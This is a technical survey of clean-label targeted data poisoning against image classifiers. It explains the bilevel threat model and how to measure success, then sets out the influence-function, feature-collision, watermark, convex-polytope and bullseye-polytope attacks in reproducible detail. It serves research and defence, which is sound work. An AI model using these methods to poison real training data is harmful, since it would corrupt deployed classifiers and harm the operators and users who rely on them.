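# Clean-label targeted poisoning of image classifiers: how many poisoned images it takes and when it fails

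## What the attack does and how its cost is measured

Clean-label targeted poisoning is an attack on image classifiers. The attacker makes small changes to a few training images, which keep their correct labels, so that a network trained on them gives one particular test image a wrong label the attacker has chosen. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Developers often gather those pictures from the web, where anyone can post one. The papers that introduced these attacks, from 2018 onwards, report success with a single altered image, or with 1% of the training set or less. How serious a threat these figures represent depends on what else the attacker needed, which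 differs a good deal between papers.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants it to pass one particular bag as safe. The picture of that bag is the target image, and "safe" is the poison class, the wrong class that the attacker wants the target to receive. The attacker can alter only a small part of the training set, so they slightly change the pixels of some pictures that really do show safe luggage. These altered pictures are the poisons. (Some papers call the class they come from the "base class"; it is normally the same as the poison class.) A person checking the training set sees safe luggage with the label "safe". The operators train the system, find nothing wrong when they measure its accuracy on validation images, and deploy it. It works normally on other luggage but passes the attacker's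 bag as safe.

The attacker cannot edit the target image, because it comes from the operator's camera at test time, and cannot choose any labels, because the victim's own annotators assign them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the restriction on labels as a "label limit" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This restriction makes the problem hard. Without it, as Geiping and colleagues point out, the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, and a deep network would fit that example along with all the others. A clean-label attacker has to cause the same misclassification using correctly labeled images.

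Clean-label targeted poisoning is easy to confuse with three better-known attacks. An adversarial example is a test image that the attacker alters to fool a trained network. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, often a small patch, during training and must then add it to the test image as well. An availability attack poisons the training data to lower overall accuracy, whereas targeted poisoning leaves overall accuracy roughly unchanged, so ordinary validation does not catch it.

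### The two-level problem

Geiping and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimization problem inside another. For a single target image it reads:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

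The right-hand side describes the victim's training. There are $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the change the attacker adds to the pixels of image $i$. $F(x, \theta)$ is the network's output for an image $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. The victim looks for weights that minimize the average loss over the training set. The resulting weights, $\theta(\Delta)$, depend on the attacker's changes.

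On the left-hand side, the attacker's loss is low when the trained network puts the target image $x^t$ in the poison class $y^{\text{adv}}$. The attacker picks $\Delta$, the full collection of pixel changes, from a permitted set $\mathcal{C}$. This set allows changes to at most $P$ of the $N$ images ($\Delta_i = 0$ for the rest) and limits the change in any pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$.

The formula reflects the threat model, in which the attacker changes neither the labels $y_i$ nor the target image $x^t$. The target image does not appear in the victim's half of the problem, so the attacker can influence its classification only through the weights. The formula has no term to preserve accuracy on other images. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with a second term that keeps the loss on clean validation images low.

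For simple models, an attacker can solve this problem more or less as written. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes early attacks on support vector machines and similar classifiers that relied on solving the inner problem exactly. Attackers can't do this for deep networks. To improve a pixel, the attacker needs to know how a small change in it would alter the loss on the target, and the pixel affects that loss only through the whole training run.

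CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Training on it for 40 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 takes about 15,600 weight updates, each of which depends on the one before. ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, has around 11 million weights. Storing them after every update would take about 700 gigabytes for a single step of the attacker's optimization, before counting any other intermediate results. Recomputing them instead saves memory but takes more time. In an early attempt in 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through several training steps, but according to Goldblum and colleagues, the memory demands limited them to making one poison at a time, against a single-layer network.

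Even with more hardware, the attacker usually could not predict which network training will produce. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting weights, the order of the batches and any random changes to the images during training. The attacker usually knows none of these, so $\theta(\Delta)$ is really a distribution over possible networks. Every practical attack therefore replaces the true problem with an easier one, and the attacks differ mainly in which substitute they use.

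### How the victim trains

How good a substitute is depends on how much of the network the victim trains. The feature extractor, which is every layer before the last, turns an image into a vector of numbers called the image's features. The last layer predicts the image's class from that vector.

In frozen-extractor transfer learning, the victim takes a pretrained feature extractor, leaves it fixed, and trains only a new last layer. A pretrained extractor can improve accuracy when the victim has little data. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and got about 60% test accuracy from random weights, against 80% when they started from an extractor pretrained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Freezing the extractor also helps an attacker who has a copy of it. The poisons cannot change the extractor, so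 the attacker can compute exactly which features each poison will have when the victim trains.

With end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts from a pretrained network but trains all of its layers. The features change during training, so the attacker's calculation becomes approximate. When the victim trains from scratch, every layer starts from random weights, and the poisons are in the data from the first step. The network may never learn the features the attacker planned around.

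Terminology differs between papers. Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for the case in which only the last layer changes, while Schwarzschild and colleagues use "transfer learning" for a benchmark that also freezes the feature extractor.

### What the attacker knows

Under one of several conventions, a white-box attacker knows the victim's weights, a grey-box attacker knows only the architecture (the number, type and arrangement of the layers), and a black-box attacker knows neither. *Witches' Brew* is grey-box in this sense because the attacker knows the architecture but not the starting weights, the batches or the data augmentation (the random crops and flips that victims commonly apply to each image every time they use it).

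"White-box" is the least consistently used of the three terms. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) reserves it for an adversary who has the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters and the weights at every training step. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an attacker who knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. When the victim trains from scratch, this second attacker is grey-box by the convention above and could hardly be anything stronger, because the final weights do not exist yet when the attacker has to hand over the poisons.

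With a frozen extractor, white-box knowledge is much more plausible. Most transfer learning starts from a handful of public models, as Goldblum and colleagues note, and an attacker can download the same ones. An attacker without the victim's network trains or borrows a substitute, called a surrogate, and makes poisons that work against it, hoping they will also work on the victim's network.

These attackers also need the target image in advance, however much they know about the network. Cinà and colleagues note that earlier work seldom stated this requirement, although some attacks depend on it. In the luggage example, the attacker would need an image very close to the one the security camera will take.

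### What an attack costs

The main measure of what an attack requires is its poison budget, the number of training images the attacker may alter. Papers usually give it as a share of the training set, often 1%. That is 25 images in a set of 2,500, 500 in the full CIFAR-10 training set, and more than 10,000 in ImageNet, which has over a million. The poisons make up a larger share of the class they come from, ten times larger if there are ten equal classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1% while varying the size of the training set, and found that some attacks grew stronger as the set grew while another grew weaker. Comparing two attacks therefore requires the number of poisoned images as well as the percentage.

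The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ limits the visible change to each poison. It is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8 is about 3% of the scale and a bound of 32 about 12.5%. The assumption is that a person will still give the image its original label if no pixel changes much, which is doubtful for the larger bounds. Some attacks had no hard bound, only a penalty on large changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced poisons from papers that described their attacks as clean-label and found visible damage, including an unrecognizable image of a cat. They used a bound of 8 for their own benchmark.

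The computation needed varies between attacks by a factor of thousands. Geiping and colleagues estimate that their own attack takes about as much as one epoch of ordinary training, and that an earlier from-scratch attack takes nearly 9,000 epochs. The difference may not matter to an attacker with one target and plenty of time on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it determines whether the attack is possible.

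The last thing to measure is how much the attacker knows about the victim model, which can't be converted into a number of images. Making five poisoned images with access to the victim's own feature extractor is not obviously easier than making 500 without it. So a statement such as "one image is enough" is not very informative without the training regime, the perturbation bound and the attacker's knowledge.

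Researchers can measure the effect of harder test conditions by holding the budget fixed and recording how far success falls, or by holding the success rate fixed and recording how much larger the budget has to become. Most retests hold the budget fixed, which doesn't show how many more poisons the attack would need. If success drops from 90% to 10% with 25 poisons, for example, 50 poisons might restore it, or even 5,000 might fail.

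### Estimating a success rate

To run one trial, a researcher picks a target image and a poison class, makes the poisons, trains a victim network on the poisoned data and checks the label it gives the target. The trial succeeds only if that label is the poison class. Any other wrong label counts as a failure, which makes this a stricter test than misclassification, as Xu and colleagues observe. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed.

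Each trial requires training a network, so researchers run few of them, and chance matters a lot. If $p$ is the probability of success and the $N$ trials are independent, the standard error of the observed rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

with the observed rate standing in for $p$ in practice. An attack that succeeds in half of 30 trials has a standard error of about 9 percentage points; with 100 trials it is 5. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so 50% in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original papers on two of the main attacks used 30 and 50 trials per experiment. They ran 100 in most of their own.

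The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%, and it gives an error of zero for an attack that never succeeded. When there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues set $p = 1/2$, which gives the largest possible error, so their results contain entries like 0% plus or minus 5. This is cautious, since no successes in 100 independent trials already makes a true rate much above 3% unlikely.

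The training runs behind a success rate may also not be independent. Geiping and colleagues draw ten random cases, make one set of poisons for each, and on CIFAR-10 train eight new networks on every set. That makes 80 training runs, but some targets are far easier than others, and the eight runs on one target tend to agree. Geiping and colleagues therefore average the results within each case and compute the standard error across the ten averages. One of their rates, 32.5%, has a standard error of 12.3 points, where the formula with $N = 80$ would have given 5.2.

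A standard error doesn't account for bias in the choice of targets. Early papers tested a few fixed pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs, which Geiping and colleagues warn can give a misleading estimate of the overall success rate. Geiping and colleagues and Schwarzschild and colleagues both draw targets and classes at random.

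## Feature collision: one poisoned image, then fifty

When the victim freezes the feature extractor, the last layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. Two early attacks on modern networks started from this case. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) altered single training images by amounts too small to see. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) found a simpler way to make the poisons, then tried it on a network that trains all of its layers.

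### The influence-function attack

Koh and Liang wanted to explain a network's predictions by tracing them back to the training images responsible. Their tool, the influence function, comes from robust statistics. It estimates how a model's weights would change if one training example had slightly different values, without retraining the model. An attacker can use the same estimate to decide which pixels to change. For a training image $x$ and a target image $x^t$, the influence of the pixels of $x$ on the target's loss is

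$$\mathcal{I}(x, x^t)^\top = -\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^t, \theta)^\top \, H_\theta^{-1} \, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$ is the loss on an image with its correct label. It is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor describes how each pixel of $x$ affects the direction in which $x$ pushes the weights during training. $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts that change of push into a change in the final weights. The first factor converts the change in the weights into a change in the target's loss. The result is one number per pixel, and its sign shows whether to make the pixel brighter or darker.

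The attack moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, brings the image back within the permitted limit, retrains the last layer and repeats. Koh and Liang ran 100 rounds for each target. Their victim model was Inception v3, a large network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze everything except the last layer, which they trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 pictures of each. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 targets, or 57%. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. This is one of the few experiments that show how success grows with the number of poisoned images while everything else stays the same.

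The limit on the pixel changes was unusually strict. Each altered image had to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original, so every pixel still rounded to the same whole number between 0 and 255. Nobody could see such a change, but if this limit is taken literally, the change would also vanish when the attacker saved the picture in an ordinary 8-bit file. It is then hard to see how the poison could reach a victim who collects images from the web. Shafahi and colleagues describe the limit as 2 out of 255, and changes of that size would survive saving.

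Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data. They found that ambiguous training images made the best poisons, because the network has a high loss on them, which gives them more influence on the weights. By altering only one such image, which contained both a dog and a fish, they flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog.

They also found that the altered images moved in pixel space by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the center of its class. In the network's feature space, they moved by about as much as the typical distance there. This suggests the next attack, in which the attacker chooses where to move an image in feature space without visibly changing it.

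### How to make a collision

Shafahi and colleagues put the poison on top of the target. The attacker picks a base image $b$, an ordinary picture from the poison class, and looks for an image $p$ that looks like $b$ but has the features of the target. If $f$ is the feature extractor, the poison is

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(x^t)\|_2^2 \; + \; \beta\, \|x - b\|_2^2$$

The feature term, $\|f(x) - f(x^t)\|_2^2$, is small when the network gives the poison and the target similar features. The pixel term, $\|x - b\|_2^2$, is small when the poison resembles the base image, which leads a person to give it the base image's label. The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms. The objective puts no hard limit on the change to any one pixel. It also doesn't include the victim's training data or the last layer, so the attacker needs only the target, a base image and a copy of the extractor.

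The algorithm starts from the base image and alternates between two steps. The forward step reduces the feature term by ordinary gradient descent with step size $\lambda$:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1}) - f(x^t)\|_2^2$$

The backward step then moves the result part of the way back to the base image:

$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

This is a weighted average. If $\lambda\beta$ were 0.25, for example, the new image would be 80% $\hat{x}_i$ and 20% $b$. Over the iterations, the averaging removes pixel changes that do little to bring the features together and leaves those that help a lot.

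The poisoned image is correctly labeled, but its features match the target's. When the victim trains on it, the last layer has to assign the poison's class to that point in feature space. The target is at almost the same point, so the classifier tends to give it the same class.

### One poison against a frozen extractor

For a direct comparison, Shafahi and colleagues used the same task as Koh and Liang: a frozen InceptionV3, dogs against fish, and 900 training images of each. They removed test images that also appeared in the training set, since an attacker could otherwise succeed trivially by using one picture as both base and target. Each of the remaining 1,099 test images served as the target once. For every target, they made a single poison image (about 0.06% of the training set), added it to the 1,800 clean images and trained a new last layer from random weights.

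All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. Dropping the pixel term and limiting each pixel's change to 2 out of 255 still gave a 100% success rate. Changes that small leave little doubt that the poisons are clean-label.

The comparison with the earlier 57% is slightly uneven. Koh and Liang altered an image the victim already had, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one, and the limits on pixel changes may have differed too. Even so, feature collision did far better with one poison, without retraining the last layer at every step.

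Adding the poison rotated the decision boundary, the surface in feature space that separates dogs from fish, by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, probably because the feature space has 2,048 dimensions and ordinary images hardly vary along many of them. The boundary can turn in those directions without crossing many ordinary images. Koh and Liang observed that their attack also pushed the training image in a direction of low variance.

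Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. They attribute it here to the last layer having 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 training images. Each image adds one equation for the weights to satisfy, so there are more unknowns than equations, and an exact solution exists as long as no images are duplicates. The victim can therefore always fit the poison, even when it lies among images of the other class. With 10,000 training images, there might be no exact solution, and the last layer could then misclassify the poison and leave the boundary roughly where it was.

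A further experiment with three classes doesn't test this limitation, because the last layer could still fit all the training images. Adding 900 cats raised the number of images to 2,700, but it also added another 2,048 weights. The attack succeeded on all 100 targets tested. In the published reviews from NIPS 2018, the conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer asked for weaker claims about transfer learning or more evidence for them.

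Fitting the poison is also not enough by itself, because the target has to follow it. Suppose the last layer computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + c$ and assigns the poison class when the score is positive. Two images can differ in score by no more than the length of $w$ times the distance between their features, so

$$s(x^t) \;\geq\; s(p) - \|w\|\,\|f(x^t) - f(p)\|$$

If a poison scores 1, the weight vector has length 0.2, and the target is 3 units from the poison in feature space, then the target must score at least $1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.4$, which puts it on the poison's side of the boundary. The score and the vector length are invented for illustration, but 3 is the distance at which Shafahi and colleagues stopped optimizing. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) state the same condition geometrically in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. The attack works if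 the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary. In the example, the boundary is $1/0.2 = 5$ units from the poison. If the weight vector had length 0.5, the boundary would be only 2 units away, and the target would no longer be guaranteed to fall on the poison's side, although it still might.

The victim's clean data limit how short the weight vector $w$ can be. If the poison scores 1 and some training image of the target's class scores −1, the length of $w$ must be at least 2 divided by the distance between them. A length of 0.2 therefore requires every such image to be at least 10 units from the poison. Since the poison sits next to the target, a short $w$ is easiest to get when the target lies far from the rest of its class.

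### Why one poison fails when every layer trains

Shafahi and colleagues then attacked a network whose layers were all still being trained. They call this "end-to-end training", but it was a short fine-tuning run. They started with a small version of AlexNet, an older network design, trained for 200 epochs on clean CIFAR-10. They then trained it for ten more epochs on the same data plus the poisons, with a very low learning rate.

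The algorithm again produced a poison whose features overlapped with the target's, this time using a frog as the base image and an airplane as the target. After the ten epochs, however, the decision boundary had barely moved, and the poison's features were back among those of the frogs while the target's were still among those of the airplanes.

The collision depends on flaws in the early layers, which turn a faint pattern of pixels into the features of an airplane. When the feature extractor is frozen, the victim can fit the poison only by moving the decision boundary. When every layer trains, the victim can also correct the early layers so that the poison has the features of a frog again. This correction lowers the loss on the poison and separates it from the target in feature space, because the target never contained the faint pattern.

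Feature collision can work even when the victim updates the feature extractor. Shafahi and colleagues got it to work on their fine-tuned network by adding a watermark and using many base images. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that the attack fails whenever the extractor is updated, which fairly describes a single poison without these additions but is too strong as a general rule.

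### Watermarks and many base images

The watermark is a faint copy of the target laid over the base image before optimization. With opacity $\gamma$, the new base image is

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, x^t + (1 - \gamma)\, b$$

At 30% opacity, each pixel is 30% target and 70% base. The poison now contains visible features of the target, such as the outline of a wing, as well as a pattern that exploits flaws in the extractor. Correcting a few filters can't make the network ignore these features, because it also uses them to recognize the target.

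Using many different base images makes the correction harder still. If all the poisons came from one frog, the network could learn to recognize that frog under every perturbation. This kind of training, on correctly labeled perturbed images, is a standard defense against adversarial examples. With fifty different frogs, the network would need features that separate the target from all fifty poisons at once, and Shafahi and colleagues found that their fairly small network often did not learn them. As the poisons moved back towards the frogs, the target moved with them and crossed the boundary, which turned by only fractions of a degree. In the attack on a frozen extractor, the boundary moves and the target stays where it is.

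The experiments used 1 to 70 poisoned images, with 30 random targets for each number. Success rose steadily with the number of poisons and was lower with a 20% watermark than with a 30% one. With 50 poisons (about 0.1% of CIFAR-10), around 60% of the attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. When the targets were randomly chosen airplanes and the poisons were frog images, 53% of the attacks succeeded.

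The 60% comes from only 30 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%, and the gap between birds and airplanes may be due to chance.

Shafahi and colleagues also chose 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the lowest confidence. Attacks using 50 poisons each succeeded against 70% of these, compared with 53% of random airplanes. The researchers reasoned that such images lie far from the rest of their class, so the network can change its answer for them with little effect on other images. This fits the linear example above, and later work on easy and hard targets supports the general idea. The 17-point difference is weak evidence, though, because its standard error is about 11 points if the 53% comes from 30 trials like the other results.

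To see which parts of the attack mattered, Shafahi and colleagues removed one at a time, still using 50 poisons. The attack failed when all the poisons came from one base image, when they skipped the optimization but kept the watermark, and when they left out the watermark but kept the optimization. The test is very narrow, because they illustrate these failures with a single airplane image, which the clean network classified correctly with only about 70% probability.

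*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) provides broader evidence that the watermark matters. It compared feature collision with its own new attack under the same fine-tuning conditions and found that feature collision failed without the watermark. The two papers share authors, so this is not an independent check, but these authors had no obvious reason to understate their earlier attack's dependence on the watermark.

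### What the fifty-poison result covers

The increase from one poisoned image to fifty doesn't measure how many more an attacker needs against a network that trains all its layers, because the dataset, the network and the number of classes also changed. The fifty-image attack added a watermark, and it succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 100% for the single image. Tests with 1 to 70 poisoned images show how success grows with the number of poisons, but only for the network in the fifty-image experiment.

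The victim network was also unusually inaccurate, classifying only 74.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly even though it fit its training images perfectly. The ResNet-18 models that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained with data augmentation reached 95%. Shafahi and colleagues kept their network small because they had to retrain it hundreds of times to measure a success rate. A network that memorizes its training set and generalizes poorly may be easier to poison, and Schwarzschild and colleagues did find much lower success rates when they retested feature collision against ResNet-18.

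It is also unusual to use the same data for pretraining and fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the attacker in this setup can tamper with the training set only for the last few epochs. A developer who already has a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 has little reason to collect the same images again, with fifty poisoned ones added, and train for ten more epochs. In ordinary transfer learning, the new data would come from a different task.

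The result also doesn't extend to training from scratch, where the attacker has no finished feature extractor to copy. Huang and colleagues tested feature-collision poisons in that setting, with dogs as the poison class and birds as targets, and recorded 0% success at every budget.

### Does a 30% overlay still count as clean-label?

The watermark changes pixels far more than later attacks allow. Each pixel changes by $\gamma$ times the difference between target and base. With a 30% overlay ($\gamma = 0.3$), a pixel that is 200 in the base and 40 in the target drops by 48, and the largest possible change is about 76. To stay within a bound of 8, the target and base would have to differ by at most 26 at every pixel, which is very unlikely for a frog and an airplane.

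Shafahi and colleagues defend the overlay by arguing that people would still label the images correctly. They say a 30% overlay is often hard to recognize because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and blurry, though they concede that a 50% overlay is noticeable. They add that someone checking the data would not know what the target looks like and would probably not see all the poisons side by side. Their dog poisons with a faint bird look cleaner than their frog poisons with a faint airplane, and they admit that some of the frogs look tampered with. For larger images, they suggest hiding the target in the scene, for instance by placing the airplane in the sky behind the frog.

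Other researchers were less satisfied with how feature-collision poisons look. The unrecognizable cat that Schwarzschild and colleagues got when they reproduced earlier attacks was one of these poisons. Zhu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original attack, write that the optimization tends to paint parts of the target into the poison, because that is often the easiest way to match hundreds or thousands of feature values at once. They show pictures of hooks, altered to match a fish, in which a tail or nearly a whole fish is visible. These came from a harder version of the attack that had to fool several networks together, so they probably exaggerate the problem for a single network.

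Some of the disagreement is about what "clean-label" means. A dog with a faint bird over it probably qualifies if a person only has to choose the same label, but many of the watermarked images would probably fail if the poison must also escape notice. Another objection is that a clean-label attacker isn't allowed to add the target to the training set under the wrong label, and fifty pictures that are each 30% target come close to doing that. The watermark failed without optimization, which suggests that the attack is more than diluted mislabeling, but that was tested on only one airplane image.

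A test with human labelers could settle the narrower question, but *Poison Frogs!* reports none and instead prints sample images for readers to judge. For a later attack, *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports such a test on 500 synthetic images, used as base images for poisons, and 500 natural CIFAR-10 images. Annotators who did not know which were which chose the intended class for 96.8% of the synthetic images and 93% of the natural ones. A test of whether people notice tampering would also need clean images, because people sometimes flag those too. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), experts from data-labeling companies looked for poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean ones.

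## Surrounding the target in feature space: convex polytope and bullseye polytope

To cause a feature collision, the attacker needs a copy of the victim's feature extractor, because the faint pattern in a poison exploits that particular network's filters. A second network with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights learns somewhat different filters, so the same pattern may give the poison quite different features in that network. Zhu and colleagues add that two networks with different accuracies must have different features, because the last layer is a linear classifier whose best weights depend only on the features it receives.

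The pattern may still have some effect on the second network. Earlier research on adversarial examples found that networks trained on similar data share some weaknesses, so a small change to an image can fool several of them. An attacker can therefore train several surrogates and look for poisons that collide with the target in all of them. Zhu and colleagues used this version of feature collision as a baseline. The requirement on each poison is strict, and the collision may still fail in the victim's network. Their own attack, convex polytope, is less strict because the poisons can stay some distance from the target as long as they surround it in feature space.

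### Why surrounding the target is enough

Suppose the attacker has $k$ poisons, and the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$f(x^t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j f(p_j), \qquad a_j \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j = 1$$

The points that satisfy this for some choice of weights $a_j$ form a convex polytope around the poisons, which for three poisons is a triangle with one poison at each corner. The last layer's score is again $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + c$, positive for the poison class. Because the weights add up to 1,

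$$s(x^t) = w \cdot \sum_j a_j f(p_j) + c = \sum_j a_j \big(w \cdot f(p_j) + c\big) = \sum_j a_j\, s(p_j)$$

When the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors, a linear classifier's score for the target is the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. If every poison has a positive score, so does the target, so any linear classifier that puts all the poisons in the poison class also puts the target there. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the poison class's score and each other class's score.

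For example, put three poisons at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6) in a plane, and the target at (1, 2). The target is one half of the first poison plus one sixth of the second plus one third of the third. If the poisons score 2, 6 and 3, the target scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. No straight line can leave all three poisons on one side and the target on the other, even though the nearest poison is more than 2 units from the target.

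Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target is outside the polytope, a flat boundary can separate the two, so at least one linear classifier fits all the poisons and still classifies the target correctly. The victim's clean data help determine whether training produces such a classifier.

In a real feature space, the polytope is extremely thin. Five poisons span at most four dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so in an unfamiliar network the target will almost never lie exactly inside. Being close can be enough, because the bound for a single poison extends to several:

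$$s(x^t) \;\geq\; \sum_j a_j\, s(p_j) \;-\; \|w\|\, \Big\|f(x^t) - \sum_j a_j f(p_j)\Big\|$$

A colliding poison works if the target ends up near that one poison in the victim's feature space. With a polytope, the target can end up near any point between the poisons, so the attack can tolerate larger differences between the surrogates and the victim.

### How convex polytope makes its poisons

With $m$ surrogate feature extractors $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and a base image $b_j$ for each poison, the attacker solves

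$$\min_{\{p_j\},\,\{a^{(i)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f_i(x^t) - \sum_{j} a_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(x^t)\|^2}$$

where each set of weights $a^{(i)}$ is nonnegative and sums to 1, and no pixel of $p_j$ differs from $b_j$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The numerator is the squared distance from the target to a point in the polytope. Dividing by the squared length of the target's feature vector prevents a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. Every surrogate has its own weights, so the target can lie in a different part of the polytope in each.

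In each round, the algorithm holds the poisons fixed and finds the best weights for each surrogate, then takes one gradient step on the pixels and clips any change that exceeds the bound. Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 rounds.

More surrogates make the poisons more likely to work on an unseen network, but all the surrogates have to fit in memory. Dropout adds variety while using almost no extra memory. It switches off a random subset of each surrogate's units in every round, so the poisons have to work against many variants of the same network. Zhu and colleagues trained six architectures at three dropout rates each, for 18 surrogates in total.

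A victim who trains every layer can undo the arrangement of poisons around the target, just as with feature collision. For this case, Zhu and colleagues applied the objective to the features at several depths of each surrogate. Features from shallower layers separate the classes less well, so the target is more likely to fall outside its own class there. The added layers also act as smaller surrogates.

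### Five poisons among 500 images

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10. They pretrained the networks on 4,800 images from each class, then fine-tuned the victims on 500 of the remaining images, 50 per class. For each of 50 target frogs, the attacker altered five of the 50 ship images to make the victim classify that frog as a ship. Those five images are 10% of the ships and 1% of the fine-tuning set, which the abstract calls the training set.

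The perturbation bound was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 out of 255, about three times the bound of 8 that Schwarzschild and colleagues chose for their benchmark. They also reproduced the attack at its original bound and called one poisoned airplane image "extremely noisy".

Six of the eight victim architectures also appeared among the surrogates, with different weights (the grey-box case), while ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did not (black-box). With frozen extractors, convex polytope succeeded against close to half of the targets or more on most victims. The ensemble version of feature collision did not exceed 50% on any victim. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that convex polytope has a hard pixel bound in this comparison, while feature collision has only a penalty. However, Zhu and colleagues report using the same bound in all their experiments, so the objection seems to fit the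 original feature collision attack better than the ensemble version.

Two features of the setup helped the attacker. The victim's fine-tuning settings made the last layer overfit the 500 images, and the guarantee holds only if the victim fits the poisons. The surrogates had also trained on the same 48,000 images as the victim's feature extractor. Zhu and colleagues found that poisons could still transfer when the surrogates and the feature extractor shared no training images, but when another group repeated that test, the attack succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

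With end-to-end fine-tuning, poisons made from last-layer features almost never worked, and they never worked on ResNet-50, even though it was one of the surrogate architectures. Using features from several layers raised the success rate above 60% on all four grey-box victims. GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates, remained very hard to attack. With 50 targets, the standard error of a 60% success rate is about 7 percentage points.

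### Moving the target to the center

The convex polytope objective reaches zero as soon as the target lies anywhere in the polytope, even on its edge, so the optimization then has nothing left to improve. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) found that the target tends to end up near the edge. In the triangle above, a target at (3, 0) gives an objective of zero because it lies midway between two of the poisons. If its features shift slightly downwards in the victim's network, it leaves the triangle. A target at the center, (2, 2), can move 1.4 units in any direction and stay inside.

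Bullseye polytope aims for the center by giving all the poisons equal weight. The weights $a_j^{(i)}$ become $1/k$, and the attacker minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f_i(x^t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(x^t)\|^2}$$

over the poisons alone, with the same pixel bound.

This looks like feature collision with several poisons, and Zhu and colleagues describe their ensemble baseline as the equal-weight case of convex polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that it isn't. For one surrogate, writing $\bar{f}$ for the average of the poisons' features,

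$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \|f(p_j) - f(x^t)\|^2 = \|\bar{f} - f(x^t)\|^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \|f(p_j) - \bar{f}\|^2$$

Feature collision minimizes the left-hand side. Bullseye polytope minimizes only the first term on the right, up to scaling. The other term grows as the poisons move apart, so dropping it lets them spread out around the target.

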